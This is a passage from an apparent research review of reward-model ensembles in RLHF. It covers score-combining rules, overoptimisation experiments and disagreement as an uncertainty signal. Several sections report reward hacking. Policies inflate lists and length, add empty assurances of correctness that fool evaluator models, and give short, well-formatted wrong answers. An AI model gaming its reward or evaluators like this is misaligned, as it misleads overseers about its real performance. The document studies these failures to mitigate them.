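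The same can happen when reward models choose among three or more responses. Suppose one member has learned to reward length and another to reward bullet points. A correct plain answer that neither ranks first, but both score fairly highly, can have a better average than a long answer that only the first scores highly and a bulleted one that only the second does. This can't happen with two responses, because if every member scores the worse response higher, so does their average. For the ensemble to be right in a pairwise accuracy test, at least one member must be right, and by a large enough margin to outweigh any that are wrong. Pairwise tests may therefore understate what this mechanism could contribute to best-of-n.

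Lin, Tan and colleagues also calculate how combining models changes the probability of an error. Suppose a model uses two reliable features and three shortcuts, and in the new domain each shortcut has a 30% chance of pointing to a particular wrong answer. All three shortcuts must point to that answer to outweigh the reliable features, which has a probability of 2.7%. If a second model uses two other reliable features and three other shortcuts, the combined model has four reliable features, so at least five of the six shortcuts must point to the wrong answer, which has a probability of 1.1%.

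One test of the theory used images of digits with 32 coloured patches. Each patch's colour indicated the digit in training but was often misleading at test time. Two networks that differed only in their starting values scored 71.1% and 71.8% under the mildest shift, and 78.6% together. Under the most severe shift, they scored about 26% each and 29.3% together. With only one coloured patch, averaging hardly helped because both networks learned the same shortcut.

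So when a dataset contains many shortcuts, an ensemble whose members all train on that dataset already gets some of this benefit. Different preference data should matter most when one shortcut dominates one dataset and is absent or reversed in another. Length is a plausible example, since annotators tended to prefer the longer response in Anthropic Helpful but not in Anthropic Harmless. None of these experiments tested this on reward models.

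The members also need to have similar influence on the average. Lin, Tan and colleagues show that an overconfident member can dominate the result, and that adding a member with no reliable features can make the ensemble worse than its better member alone. Reward models trained on different data are prone to the first problem. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a member trained on pairs where 90% of annotators agree learns score differences of about 2.2, while one trained on pairs where 60% agree learns differences of about 0.4. In a plain average of raw scores, the first member would count more than five times as much as the second, even if it is less accurate on the new domain.

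### A new domain as a mixture of old ones

Sometimes a new domain is new only in its proportions. A developer with one reward model for chat and another for code may need to score an assistant whose users ask for both. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, analysed this situation for predictors in general. Their main assumptions, put in terms of reward models, are these:

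- Each member has an average loss of at most ε on inputs from its own training distribution, called its source. An input here is a prompt with a response.
- The target distribution is a mixture of the sources, in proportions that may be unknown.
- Each input has one correct score, the same in every source.
- For any input, one can compute how probable it is under each source.
- The loss is bounded and convex, which means that the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses.

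Their first result shows how fixed weights can fail. Suppose there are only two inputs, a and b, with correct scores 1 and 0. One member was trained only on a and always returns 1, while the other was trained only on b and always returns 0, so each is perfect on its own source. If the target contains a and b equally often, a fixed average with weight z on the first member returns z for both inputs. Its error is 1 − z on a and z on b, so the mean error is 1/2 whatever the weight.

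The remedy is to let the weights follow the sources. If D_i(x) is the probability of input x under source i, member i gets the weight

z_i × D_i(x) / (z_1 × D_1(x) + … + z_k × D_k(x))

The first member now receives all the weight on input a, and the second receives all the weight on b, so the error is zero. In general, if the z_i equal the target's true proportions, the denominator is the probability of x under the target, so it cancels when we average the loss over the target. Each member's loss then counts only on inputs from its own source, where it is at most ε, so the total loss is also at most ε.

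Mansour and colleagues also prove that, even when the proportions are unknown, a single choice of the z_i keeps the loss at most slightly above ε for every possible mixture. Setting all the z_i equal guarantees only a loss of at most k × ε, or 0.25 for five members with ε = 0.05. Their proof doesn't show how to find the better choice. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) gives an algorithm that searches for values that make the loss equal on all sources.

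In an experiment with Amazon reviews, Mansour and colleagues trained one model per product category (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods) to predict star ratings. They estimated the source probabilities with simple language models and set the z_i to the true proportions of the test mixture. Weights that varied with the source probabilities gave a lower error than fixed weights. However, every test review came from a category that one of the models had been trained on.

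The warning is more serious for reward models that perform worse on data from outside their own source. In the two-input example, each member has learned nothing about the other's input. Apart from the Harmless model, the reward models of Zeng and colleagues transferred much better than that, so a fixed average of those four would not fail so completely. When members do fail badly outside their own source, weights that change with the input are better in theory, and a trained router may be able to learn them.

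### A target outside every source

Optimisation can push a policy towards responses unlike any in the training data, and the mixture assumption then fails. In a follow-up, *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (2012), the same three researchers extend the guarantee to any target, but it weakens as the target moves further from the nearest mixture of the sources. In the simplest version, ε is multiplied by the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target and its probability under that mixture. If no response is more than ten times as probable under the target as under the mixture, a loss of 0.01 can grow to at most 0.1. If the target contains responses that no source could produce, the ratio is infinite and the bound places no limit on the loss. The paper proves that such bounds are nearly the best possible.

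A new preference dataset can widen the range of mixtures and bring the target closer. Another seed on an old dataset cannot.

Some evidence suggests that coverage matters for reward models. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares models trained on three preference datasets and tested on a fourth, UltraFeedback. For each model, it measures how widely the model separates preferred from rejected responses and how well its training comparisons connect to those in the test data. Two of the models, one trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and the other on PKU-SafeRLHF, separated responses reasonably well, but their training comparisons were more weakly connected to UltraFeedback. Both were less accurate on UltraFeedback than the model trained on SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes. The comparison supports the premise about coverage,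 but it tested only single models, not an ensemble.

### Conflicting labels

All three arguments assume that each response has a correct score and that the members' errors are departures from it. When datasets reward opposite things, as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless often do, averaging should not remove the difference between two members, because that difference is not an error. If one member's scores were exactly the negative of the other's, their average would be zero for every response, and the ensemble would be less informative than either member.

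Hoffman and colleagues extend the mixture theory to sources whose labels differ, but when the weights depend on the input alone, the guarantee gets worse as the target's labels diverge from those of the sources. They recover the full guarantee with weights that depend on both the input and the label, but the combined predictor may then assign probabilities that do not add up to one. For a preference pair, it could give both "A is better" and "B is better" a high probability.

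An ensemble can still be useful here if it is used to represent the disagreement rather than to find the correct score. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A. A single reward model that picks a winner has to treat A as better for everyone. An ensemble can match the split if members with 60% of the total weight prefer A and the rest prefer B. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tests this on four preference datasets. It trains members one after another, each to reduce the ensemble's remaining mismatch with people's votes. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four members matched the vote shares better than an ideal single model that always picked the majority's choice. But best-of-n and reinforcement learning need one score per response, so a developer who uses such an ensemble for either still has to decide how much each member's preference should count.

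## How are the scores combined, and how much does that protect against overoptimisation?

Using several reward models for best-of-n or reinforcement learning requires a rule for combining their scores. The simplest is to average them. More cautious rules lower a response's combined score when the models' scores for it differ, since a high score from only one model may be due to an error in that model.

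### Five rules and one example

Most experiments use one or more of these rules:

- The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of members.
- The median is the middle score.
- The minimum is the lowest score. Coste and colleagues call its use worst-case optimisation.
- The mean minus the standard deviation penalises a response in proportion to the spread of its scores.
- The mean minus c times the variance also penalises spread, with c setting the strength of the penalty. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

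Suppose three members give response A the scores 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, and response B the scores 2.6, 0.4 and 0.6. The first three columns of results show what each rule gives for these scores, with c = 0.5. The last three show the results when both of the first member's scores are 3 lower.

| Rule | A | B | Choice | A, shifted | B, shifted | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 | B | 0.00 | 0.20 | B |
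| Median | 1.00 | 0.60 | A | 0.90 | 0.40 | A |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.40 | A | −2.00 | −0.40 | B |
| Mean − standard deviation | 0.92 | 0.21 | A | −1.42 | −0.23 | B |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 0.71 | A | −1.00 | 0.11 | B |

On the original scores, the mean picks B because the first member's 2.6 outweighs the other two members' preference for A. The other, more cautious rules pick A, although the variance penalty does so only when c is above about 0.2. Picking B is better if it has a real merit that only the first member detects, but worse if it exploits a flaw in that member, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which is true.

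The mean, the variance penalty and the minimum are closely related. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the reward as a probability distribution and derives a single effective reward that is robust to errors in that distribution. For an ensemble, the standard calculation of this kind imagines an adversary who can shift weight towards the lowest-scoring members, but pays a price of τ for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The effective reward is then

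−τ × log(average of e^(−r/τ))

When τ, the penalty for changing the weights, is very large, the adversary leaves them alone and the formula gives the mean; when τ is very small, it gives the minimum. In between, if the scores are close together, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. In the example, A scores higher than B at τ = 1 (1.00 to 0.84), but B scores higher at τ = 5 (1.11 to 1.00).

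### Why the scores need a common zero

Subtracting 3 from both of the first member's scores doesn't change what this member learned, since it still scores B higher by 2.6 − 1.0 = 1.6. But the minimum now picks B, because the first member gives both responses their lowest score and so decides the result alone. The two penalised rules also switch to B. The mean's choice stays the same because the shift lowers both averages by the same amount. The median's choice also stays the same under this shift, but adding 3 to the second member's scores and subtracting 3 from the third's would make it pick B.

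One overall correction per member would not solve the problem, because a member's offset can differ from prompt to prompt, as Afrin and Shihab point out. Eisenstein and colleagues instead fix the offset during training, with the loss

preference loss + η × (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

where η is 0.01. Adding a constant to both scores changes the second term and leaves the first alone. Even a small η is therefore enough to settle the constant, and it does so without shrinking the difference between the scores. Zero comes to mean the midpoint of a typical training pair.

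This gives the members of a same-data ensemble a common zero, because they are all trained on the same pairs, but it may not do so for a mixed-data ensemble. If one dataset contains pairs of excellent answers and another contains pairs of poor ones, an average answer should score below zero on the first member and above zero on the second, even if both scores are correct. The minimum would then usually be the first member's score.

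A developer can also set the zero point of each model's scores after training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) fits several models to different parts of a dataset, subtracts an offset from each model's scores, and takes the minimum of the results. It calculates each model's offset separately for each prompt, using responses in the rest of the data.

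In best-of-n, a simpler option is to centre each member's scores by subtracting its average over the candidate responses. But with only two candidates, the minimum then no longer protects against one member overrating a response. In the example, A's scores become −0.8, 0.25 and 0.25, and B's become 0.8, −0.25 and −0.25, so the minimum picks B. After centring, a member that overrates B gives the same scores as one that underrates A, and the minimum always picks the response preferred by the member with the largest score difference between the two. With many candidates, one overrated response hardly changes the average, so the minimum regains most of its protection.

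### Why they also need a common scale

Ensemble members trained on clear-cut comparisons have more widely spread scores than members trained on contested ones. They therefore have more influence on an average of raw scores, and they also tend to set the minimum more often.

Afrin and Shihab subtract each evaluator's average score and divide by a measure of its spread, both estimated on separate data. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a recent and widely used reinforcement learning method, does something similar within each prompt. It samples several responses, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if a developer adds up several rewards before normalising, those with high variance dominate the result. *DVAO* (2026) describes an alternative called GDPO, which normalises each reward separately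 before combining them.

Normalising each member's scores separately can also amplify noise. When one member gives the responses nearly equal scores, dividing by its tiny standard deviation makes its noise as large as another member's well-founded score differences. This could happen often in a mixed-data ensemble, where some members were trained on little data relevant to the prompt.

Ranks don't depend on a reward model's zero point or scale. GOPO, a method also covered in the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, uses only the order in which a reward model ranks the responses, on the grounds that comparisons don't reliably teach the model how large the gaps between them are. In the example, two of the three members rank A first, so the mean rank picks A before and after the shift. But ranks also discard useful information about confidence. If one member trained on medical comparisons strongly prefers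 one answer and the other two slightly prefer another, the specialist is outvoted.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues would rather address the problem in training. They suggest also collecting the strength of each preference, because Bradley-Terry labels record only which response won.

### Why the minimum suits mixed-data members badly

Coste and colleagues justify taking the minimum score on the grounds that it prevents overrating as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. By that argument, training members on different preference data should help, since they are then less likely to overrate the same response. But a single member can also underrate a response, which makes the minimum too low.

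Suppose an ensemble has three members, trained on code, chat and summaries. A correct, detailed answer to a programming question scores 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0, because the summary member has learned to give long technical text low scores. A vague answer scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The correct answer ranks higher by the mean (0.83 to 0.37) and the median (1.5 to 0.4). The vague answer ranks higher by the minimum (0.2 to −1.0) and by the mean minus the standard deviation. Under these last two rules, a low score from one member with no relevant training is enough to make a good answer lose. Adding more specialists makes this more likely, because a given prompt lies outside most specialists' domains.

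This is less of a risk when the members are trained on the same data, because they are all about equally reliable on a given response. Taking the median limits the influence of a single unreliable member, but it fails if most members are unreliable and give similar scores.

Taking the minimum score is easier to justify when every member measures something that a good answer must satisfy. A developer may want a low harmlessness score to rule out an answer, however helpful it is. But a low helpfulness score can then rule out a refusal too, and with the reversed preferences that Zeng and colleagues measured, the minimum may favour an evasive answer that neither model scores very low.

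### Five seeds and a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, using Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and most of the ensemble members had 44 million. The five members of each ensemble differed only in random seed. All the prompts came from one collection of instructions, so only the policy's responses could move away from the training data. To imitate disagreement between annotators, they flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the dataset.

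In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, all three rules improved the final gold score over the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero is set, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence. None of the ensembles overoptimised with clean labels. With noisy labels, the gold score rose and then fell under the mean, but did not fall under the minimum or the variance penalty.

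Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was considerably worse because it could not move far enough from its starting point to improve.

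The cautious rules seem to have worked because they discouraged responses that only some members overrated, whereas optimising the mean led the policy towards them. With noisy labels, the variance between members' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimised their mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with c = 0.1.

Adding a fourth member to the ensemble improved performance noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little, as one would expect if the members' errors are correlated. The gains persisted with members of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly the size of the policy, and with different amounts of training data.

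### Different pretraining and human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues tested members that differed more, and trained most of them on human preferences. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times with different seeds, which also gave each copy a different sample of the pretraining text. They fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for every task and model size. Each ensemble combined five models that either differed in pretraining or shared it and differed only in fine-tuning seed. All members for a task learned from the same preference data, and the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts.

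The largest models' accuracies varied by less than one percentage point on summaries similar to their training data, but their selections differed much more. When two of these models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% of the time if they did not.

The reward models also scored each other's choices. On average, a model gave its own choice 2.88 points, models with the same pretraining gave it 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. So about half of the gap between the first and last scores came from an error, or at least a preference, shared by models with the same pretraining. Averaging over fine-tuning seeds cannot remove this shared part.

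In a summarisation test, reward models with 3 billion parameters each were used to pick the best of 64 summaries. When the summaries were ranked by the mean score of an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining, the chosen summary beat the original policy's 90% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the comparisons.

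The next table compares the win rates (%) of the rules for ensembles with different pretraining, using best-of-64 on summaries and best-of-32 on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

| Rule | Summaries, 220M members | Summaries, 3B members | Helpfulness, 3B members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Median | 71.5 | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 72.7 | 88.3 | 79.2 |
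| Mean − standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 79.7 |

Cautious rules, such as taking the minimum score, do slightly better than the mean with the smallest members and worse with the largest. In summarisation with 3-billion-parameter members, taking the minimum instead of the mean loses 1.7 of the 4.7 points gained by using an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that variance between members matters more at small scale. This also fits the results of Coste and colleagues, who used even smaller members.

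The reinforcement learning experiments used a separately trained policy for each KL coefficient. The table gives the larger reward model's average score for the summaries these policies produced. The ensembles combined their members' scores by taking the mean.

| Member size | KL coefficient | Single model | Different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
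| 220M | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770M | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770M | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3B | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3B | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With 220-million-parameter members, weakening the penalty made the summaries worse in every case, but least for the ensemble whose members were pretrained differently. With 770 million parameters, only that ensemble benefited from a weaker penalty. At 3 billion, all three benefited, and the two kinds of ensemble were equally good.

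A reward model used as a judge may miss the ensemble members' mistakes if it was trained on the same data, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than the reward model's had.

### Mistakes that every member made

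Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the optimised policies' answers with the preference data to find out what the policies had exploited.

On the helpfulness task, about 8% of responses in the preference data contained a list, and preferred responses were no more likely to contain one than rejected responses. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained a list. Training against each of three individual ensemble members had the same effect. The labels gave no visible reason to favour lists, so the members must have extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

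In summarisation, annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying from the original post, but the policy trained against the ensemble doubled both length and copying. Rewarding factual accuracy produced overly brief summaries that left out numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors. On the factual accuracy task, ensembles improved only slightly on single models, and different pretraining made little difference.

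Cautious rules offer no protection against a mistake that all members make to the same degree, because such a mistake creates no spread to penalise. If every member adds two points for a list, the mean, the median and the minimum all rise by two. The policies in this analysis were trained on the mean, but a minimum might have reduced the list habit somewhat, since the policies trained on two of the five members alone did not produce lists 50% of the time.

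Whether other preference data would have prevented these mistakes depends on what caused them. Adding a dataset in which annotators prefer concise summaries could offset the bias towards length. The bias towards lists is harder to predict because it did not come from an obvious pattern in the labels, so a new dataset would help only if it happened to contain enough comparisons in which annotators marked down unnecessary lists.

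### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles only reduce it. Their measurements differ less than their conclusions. Both found that ensembles nearly always improved on a single model, and that reinforcement learning could still overoptimise an ensemble if the KL penalty was too weak.

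Much of the difference comes from the labels. In Coste and colleagues' design, any preference the gold model had for lists or length would have counted as correct. The label noise they added was random, so it favoured no particular kind of response. The resulting errors depended partly on each member's seed, and an ensemble can reduce errors of that kind. Human labels can systematically reward a feature such as length, and Eisenstein and colleagues looked for the effects in the responses themselves instead of relying only on a score.

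The studies also differed in how they trained their policies. Coste and colleagues tracked a policy's quality over 3,000 steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence, giving it more opportunity to find a flaw shared by all ensemble members. Eisenstein and colleagues' more pessimistic result is probably the better guide for a real assistant, which is trained on human labels and optimised hard.

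### Evaluators from different model families

Both studies used small models from one family. Newer experiments have combined evaluators from several families, which usually differ in pretraining, architecture and training data at once.

In Afrin and Shihab's best-of-32 test on school mathematics, choosing the answer with the highest mean score from all five evaluators gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 problems. Using the minimum score, a penalty for disagreement or a weighted average gave 10.8%, or one more problem. The evaluator that had done best on separate problems reached 7.5% by itself. A perfect judge would have reached 37%, so every rule missed most of the problems that had a correct answer among the 32.

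The weighted average in this test used the weights that minimised the variance of the combined error. If two members' errors are independent and have variances of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2. These give a combined variance of 0.8, whereas equal weights give 1.25, which is worse than the better member alone. Such weights could help when some members are outside their domain, but estimating the weights requires examples of known quality from the domain being scored.

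Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on an ensemble than choosing among 32 answers does. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. Instead of using a reward model, they asked a language model whether each answer was correct and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that the answer must be correct.

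Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way because most of the evaluators gave high rewards to the same empty assurances. Accuracy collapsed even though averaging log probabilities is a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.001, the average log probability corresponds to a probability of only 0.16.

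Rentschler and Roberts found that giving a single evaluator some correct answers worked better than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, and declined only slightly with 1%. The experiment shows that different model families can share a weakness that optimisation will exploit. It doesn't show how members trained on different preference data would have performed, because the evaluators were general language models following an instruction and were not distinguished by preference training.

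### Members that measure different things

The members of a mixed-data ensemble may also reward different qualities, and a policy can then exploit the sum even if each member is accurate. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They used three rewards on mathematics problems, each between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one training run with equal weights, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The policy was writing short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three points. Once these dominated the samples, the policy had few correct answers left to learn from.

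The remedy in that paper is to change the weights during training. A reward's weight increases if its average is lower than the others', it varies a lot, or it has stopped improving. On three mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average accuracy of 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights and 60.7% with adaptive weights. However, its format score was 70% with adaptive weights and 94% with equal weights. A second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved with equal weights too, so equal weights do not always cause a collapse.

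These rewards were programmed rules, which cannot misjudge an answer's format or correctness the way a learned model can. Adaptive weights would be riskier with reward models trained on different preferences. A member might give low scores because the policy neglects something important, or because the prompts are outside the member's domain. In the second case, increasing its weight would give more influence to the member least able to judge the answers, much as taking the minimum score does.

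### Optimising against members trained on different preference data

Training on different data seems to make models diverge quickly. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) trains several copies of one mathematics model on separate parts of a dataset and uses them together as a source of reward. A measure of their solutions' diversity rose from 0.026 to 0.087 in the first fifth of training and then stayed about level, and combining the copies brought a measurable benefit. However, independent sampling and separate updates also contributed to the divergence, and the data contained mathematics problems, not preferences.

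The closest test of a mixed-data ensemble under optimisation comes from image generation. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined nine public reward models in a study of inpainting, where a model fills in a masked part of a picture. Several of the reward models were trained on different sets of human preferences, including PickScore (over 500,000 images), HPSv2 (798,000 choices) and HPSv3 (1.5 million pairs). Others, such as CLIPScore, measure how well a picture matches its description and were not trained on preferences. The models also differed in architecture and pretraining. Most were built to judge whole generated images, so inpainted pictures were probably unfamiliar to all of them.

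For each prompt, the inpainting model generated 16 candidates. Every reward model ranked them, and the candidates with the best and worst average rank became a preference pair for DPO. Averaging ranks avoided the need to reconcile nine different score scales.

The members had recognisable biases, with training on HPSv2's choices producing bright, detailed and vivid pictures and training on PickScore's choices producing darker, simpler and more muted ones. When GPT-4 scored the pictures for colour, those from one inpainting model, BrushNet, averaged 81.3 after training with HPSv2, 70.6 with PickScore and 78.5 with the ensemble.

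Yuan and colleagues traced the biases to the training data by having GPT-4 score 1,000 pairs of pictures from each of two datasets. Preferred pictures scored 4.1 points higher for colour than rejected ones in HPSv2's data, but a negligible 0.2 points lower in PickScore's. This explains well why HPSv2 scores vivid pictures higher. It also explains why PickScore doesn't, but not why PickScore would score muted pictures higher.

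Here averaging over datasets worked as expected, and the ensemble made a modest but useful improvement in quality. The table gives GPT-4's overall scores out of 100 for two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, on two benchmarks.

| Source of preference pairs | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX, BrushBench | FLUX, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
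| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| All nine, mean rank | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

The ensemble came second in three of the four tests and first in none. PickScore suited BrushNet, whose pictures were already vivid, and HPSv2 suited FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures were plainer. A developer who does not know in advance which reward model will suit a policy can use the ensemble and get most of the benefit either way. But PickScore alone averaged 73.4 over the four tests, and the ensemble averaged 73.3.

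The ensemble's advantage was clearer when Yuan and colleagues tuned the training settings and trained for longer. With HPSv2 as the reward model, scores from other reward models kept rising while GPT-4's scores fell, which is overoptimisation. The ensemble avoided that decline and had the best results overall. GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 86% of pairs, so it is a reasonable but imperfect judge. The study didn't test an ensemble of models trained on one dataset with different seeds, or a single model trained on all the datasets, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the different preference data.

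Removing VQAScore from the ensemble seemed to help. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked if a picture shows what the prompt describes, and it was a poor guide for both training and evaluation. Without it, GPT-4's rating on BrushBench rose from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet and from 87.6 to 89.0 for FLUX.1 Fill. Only the second gain is larger than the variation between repeated GPT-4 evaluations.

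Another of their results suggests caution about both gains. Yuan and colleagues also weighted each reward model by the GPT-4 score it had achieved alone. Those scores are within about 5% of each other, so the weights were nearly equal, yet FLUX.1 Fill's score rose by 1.6 points, more than it did when they removed VQAScore. Such a small change in the weights should rarely change which pictures win, so some of the improvement may be chance variation between training runs. Using GPT-4 both to set the weights and to judge the results may also have contributed.

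Even with nine members, some biases survived. The models trained on HPSv2's choices often received high scores from other public reward models but less favourable ones from GPT-4, which suggests that several of the reward models share biases despite their different training data. In a further experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained the policy to match the gap between two pictures' average ranks, instead of only which one ranked higher. GPT-4's scores rose to 83.7 for BrushNet and 88.5 for FLUX.1 Fill, but the method amplified the reward models' shared biases. To offset this, Yuan and colleagues gave more weight to CLIPScore and Perception Encoder, two members trained to match images with text rather than to predict human preferences.

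## Does disagreement among members reveal when the reward is unreliable?

A developer rarely knows the true quality of a policy's new responses, but can always calculate how much the ensemble's members disagree about them. The cautious combining rules treat this disagreement as a warning that the reward is unreliable. This works only if disagreement increases with the error of the average score, since that is the error a policy exploits.

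### How researchers interpret the spread of scores

A reward model's training data constrains its scores less on unfamiliar responses, so the members' scores can differ more there. Researchers therefore use the spread of those scores to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data would remove. More data does not remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the labels, as when annotators split over two equally good answers.

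Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The models' scores for a short, correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. Some of this variation may be harmless, because the Bradley-Terry formula leaves each model's zero point undetermined. Differences in zero point don't affect the predicted probability that one response beats another, so the spread in that probability is a better measure of disagreement.

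*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty, describes two main uses for the estimates. During policy training, a developer can lower or discard uncertain rewards. During data collection, a developer can ask people to label the comparisons for which the reward model's predictions are most uncertain. A more recent use is to train a policy to produce responses that ensemble members disagree about, in the hope of finding the members' mistakes.

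Banerjee and colleagues use the variance of a response's scores to adjust the KL penalty, instead of subtracting it from the reward. The policy can then move further towards responses on which the members agree. The best policy under this rule multiplies each response's starting probability by

e^(r/(β × variance))

and then rescales, with β setting the strength of the penalty. They simulated a choice among three responses, one of which had a very noisy reward estimate. Ordinary optimisation made the policy worse than its starting point in 39% of cases, and the variance-weighted version did so in 0.15%. But the simulation assumed that errors average to zero and that the variance of each error is known. A developer with a real ensemble has to estimate that variance from the members' disagreement.

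### Low disagreement can accompany a large error

Suppose again that J members have errors with variance s² and average correlation p. For any response, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus their average squared distance from that mean. The second term is the disagreement. On average over many responses, the error variance of the mean and the disagreement therefore add up to s². Afrin and Shihab show that the expected disagreement is

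s² × ((J − 1)/J) × (1 − p)

provided that the members share a zero point for each prompt. If they do not, the differences between their zero points add to the disagreement. The table gives both parts for five members with s² = 1.

| Correlation p | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The ensemble whose members disagree least is the worst of the three, so a rule that gives more weight to scores when members agree will give the most weight to the worst ensemble. With β = 1, Banerjee and colleagues' formula multiplies the odds of a response with a reward of 1 over one with a reward of 0 by about 5 at a variance of 0.64 and by about 520 at 0.16, although the ensemble with the lower variance has the less reliable average score.

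Replacing members trained on the same data with members trained on different preferences should therefore increase disagreement, even if it makes the average more accurate. A developer cannot use disagreement to tell which ensemble is more accurate, or apply one ensemble's threshold for "too much" disagreement to the other.

Disagreement can still be useful for comparing responses within one ensemble. Suppose an ensemble has five members, each with error variance s² = 1, and the correlation between their errors is p = 0.8. If an unfamiliar response triples s² while p stays at 0.8, the variance among the members' scores rises from 0.16 to 0.48, and the error variance of their average rises from 0.84 to 2.52. Higher disagreement therefore indicates larger errors as long as p stays about the same. Optimisation makes p less likely to stay the same, because it moves the policy towards responses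 that all the members overrate.

Afrin and Shihab checked the formula on two real reward models. With their estimates of s² = 0.84 and p = 0.65, the formula predicts a disagreement of 0.147, but they measured 0.176. Differences in the models' zero points could explain the excess.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose three members give a bulleted answer 2.1, 2.0 and 2.2, and a plain answer 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2. The bulleted answer may be one point better, or the two answers may be equally good and every member overrates bullet points by one point. The six scores are the same either way, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases.

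Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises this example. Each score is the sum of true quality, a zero point and an error. If a quantity h varies from response to response and averages to zero over the candidates, adding it to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error changes the shared error but leaves all the scores, and therefore the disagreement, the same. The proof applies however the members were trained, so agreement within a mixed-data ensemble doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Different training data can make a shared error less likely, but a developer needs evidence other than agreement to know that it has.

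That evidence can be an assumption about where errors come from. CARE, a method that Afrin and Shihab tested, relies on the assumption that shared errors have hidden common causes, which it estimates from the scores. In their best-of-32 mathematics test, CARE picked a correct answer for 11 of the 120 problems, and the plain mean did so for 12.

The alternative is a separate measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. But noise in a single anchor enters every member's measured error, so it looks like an error the members share.

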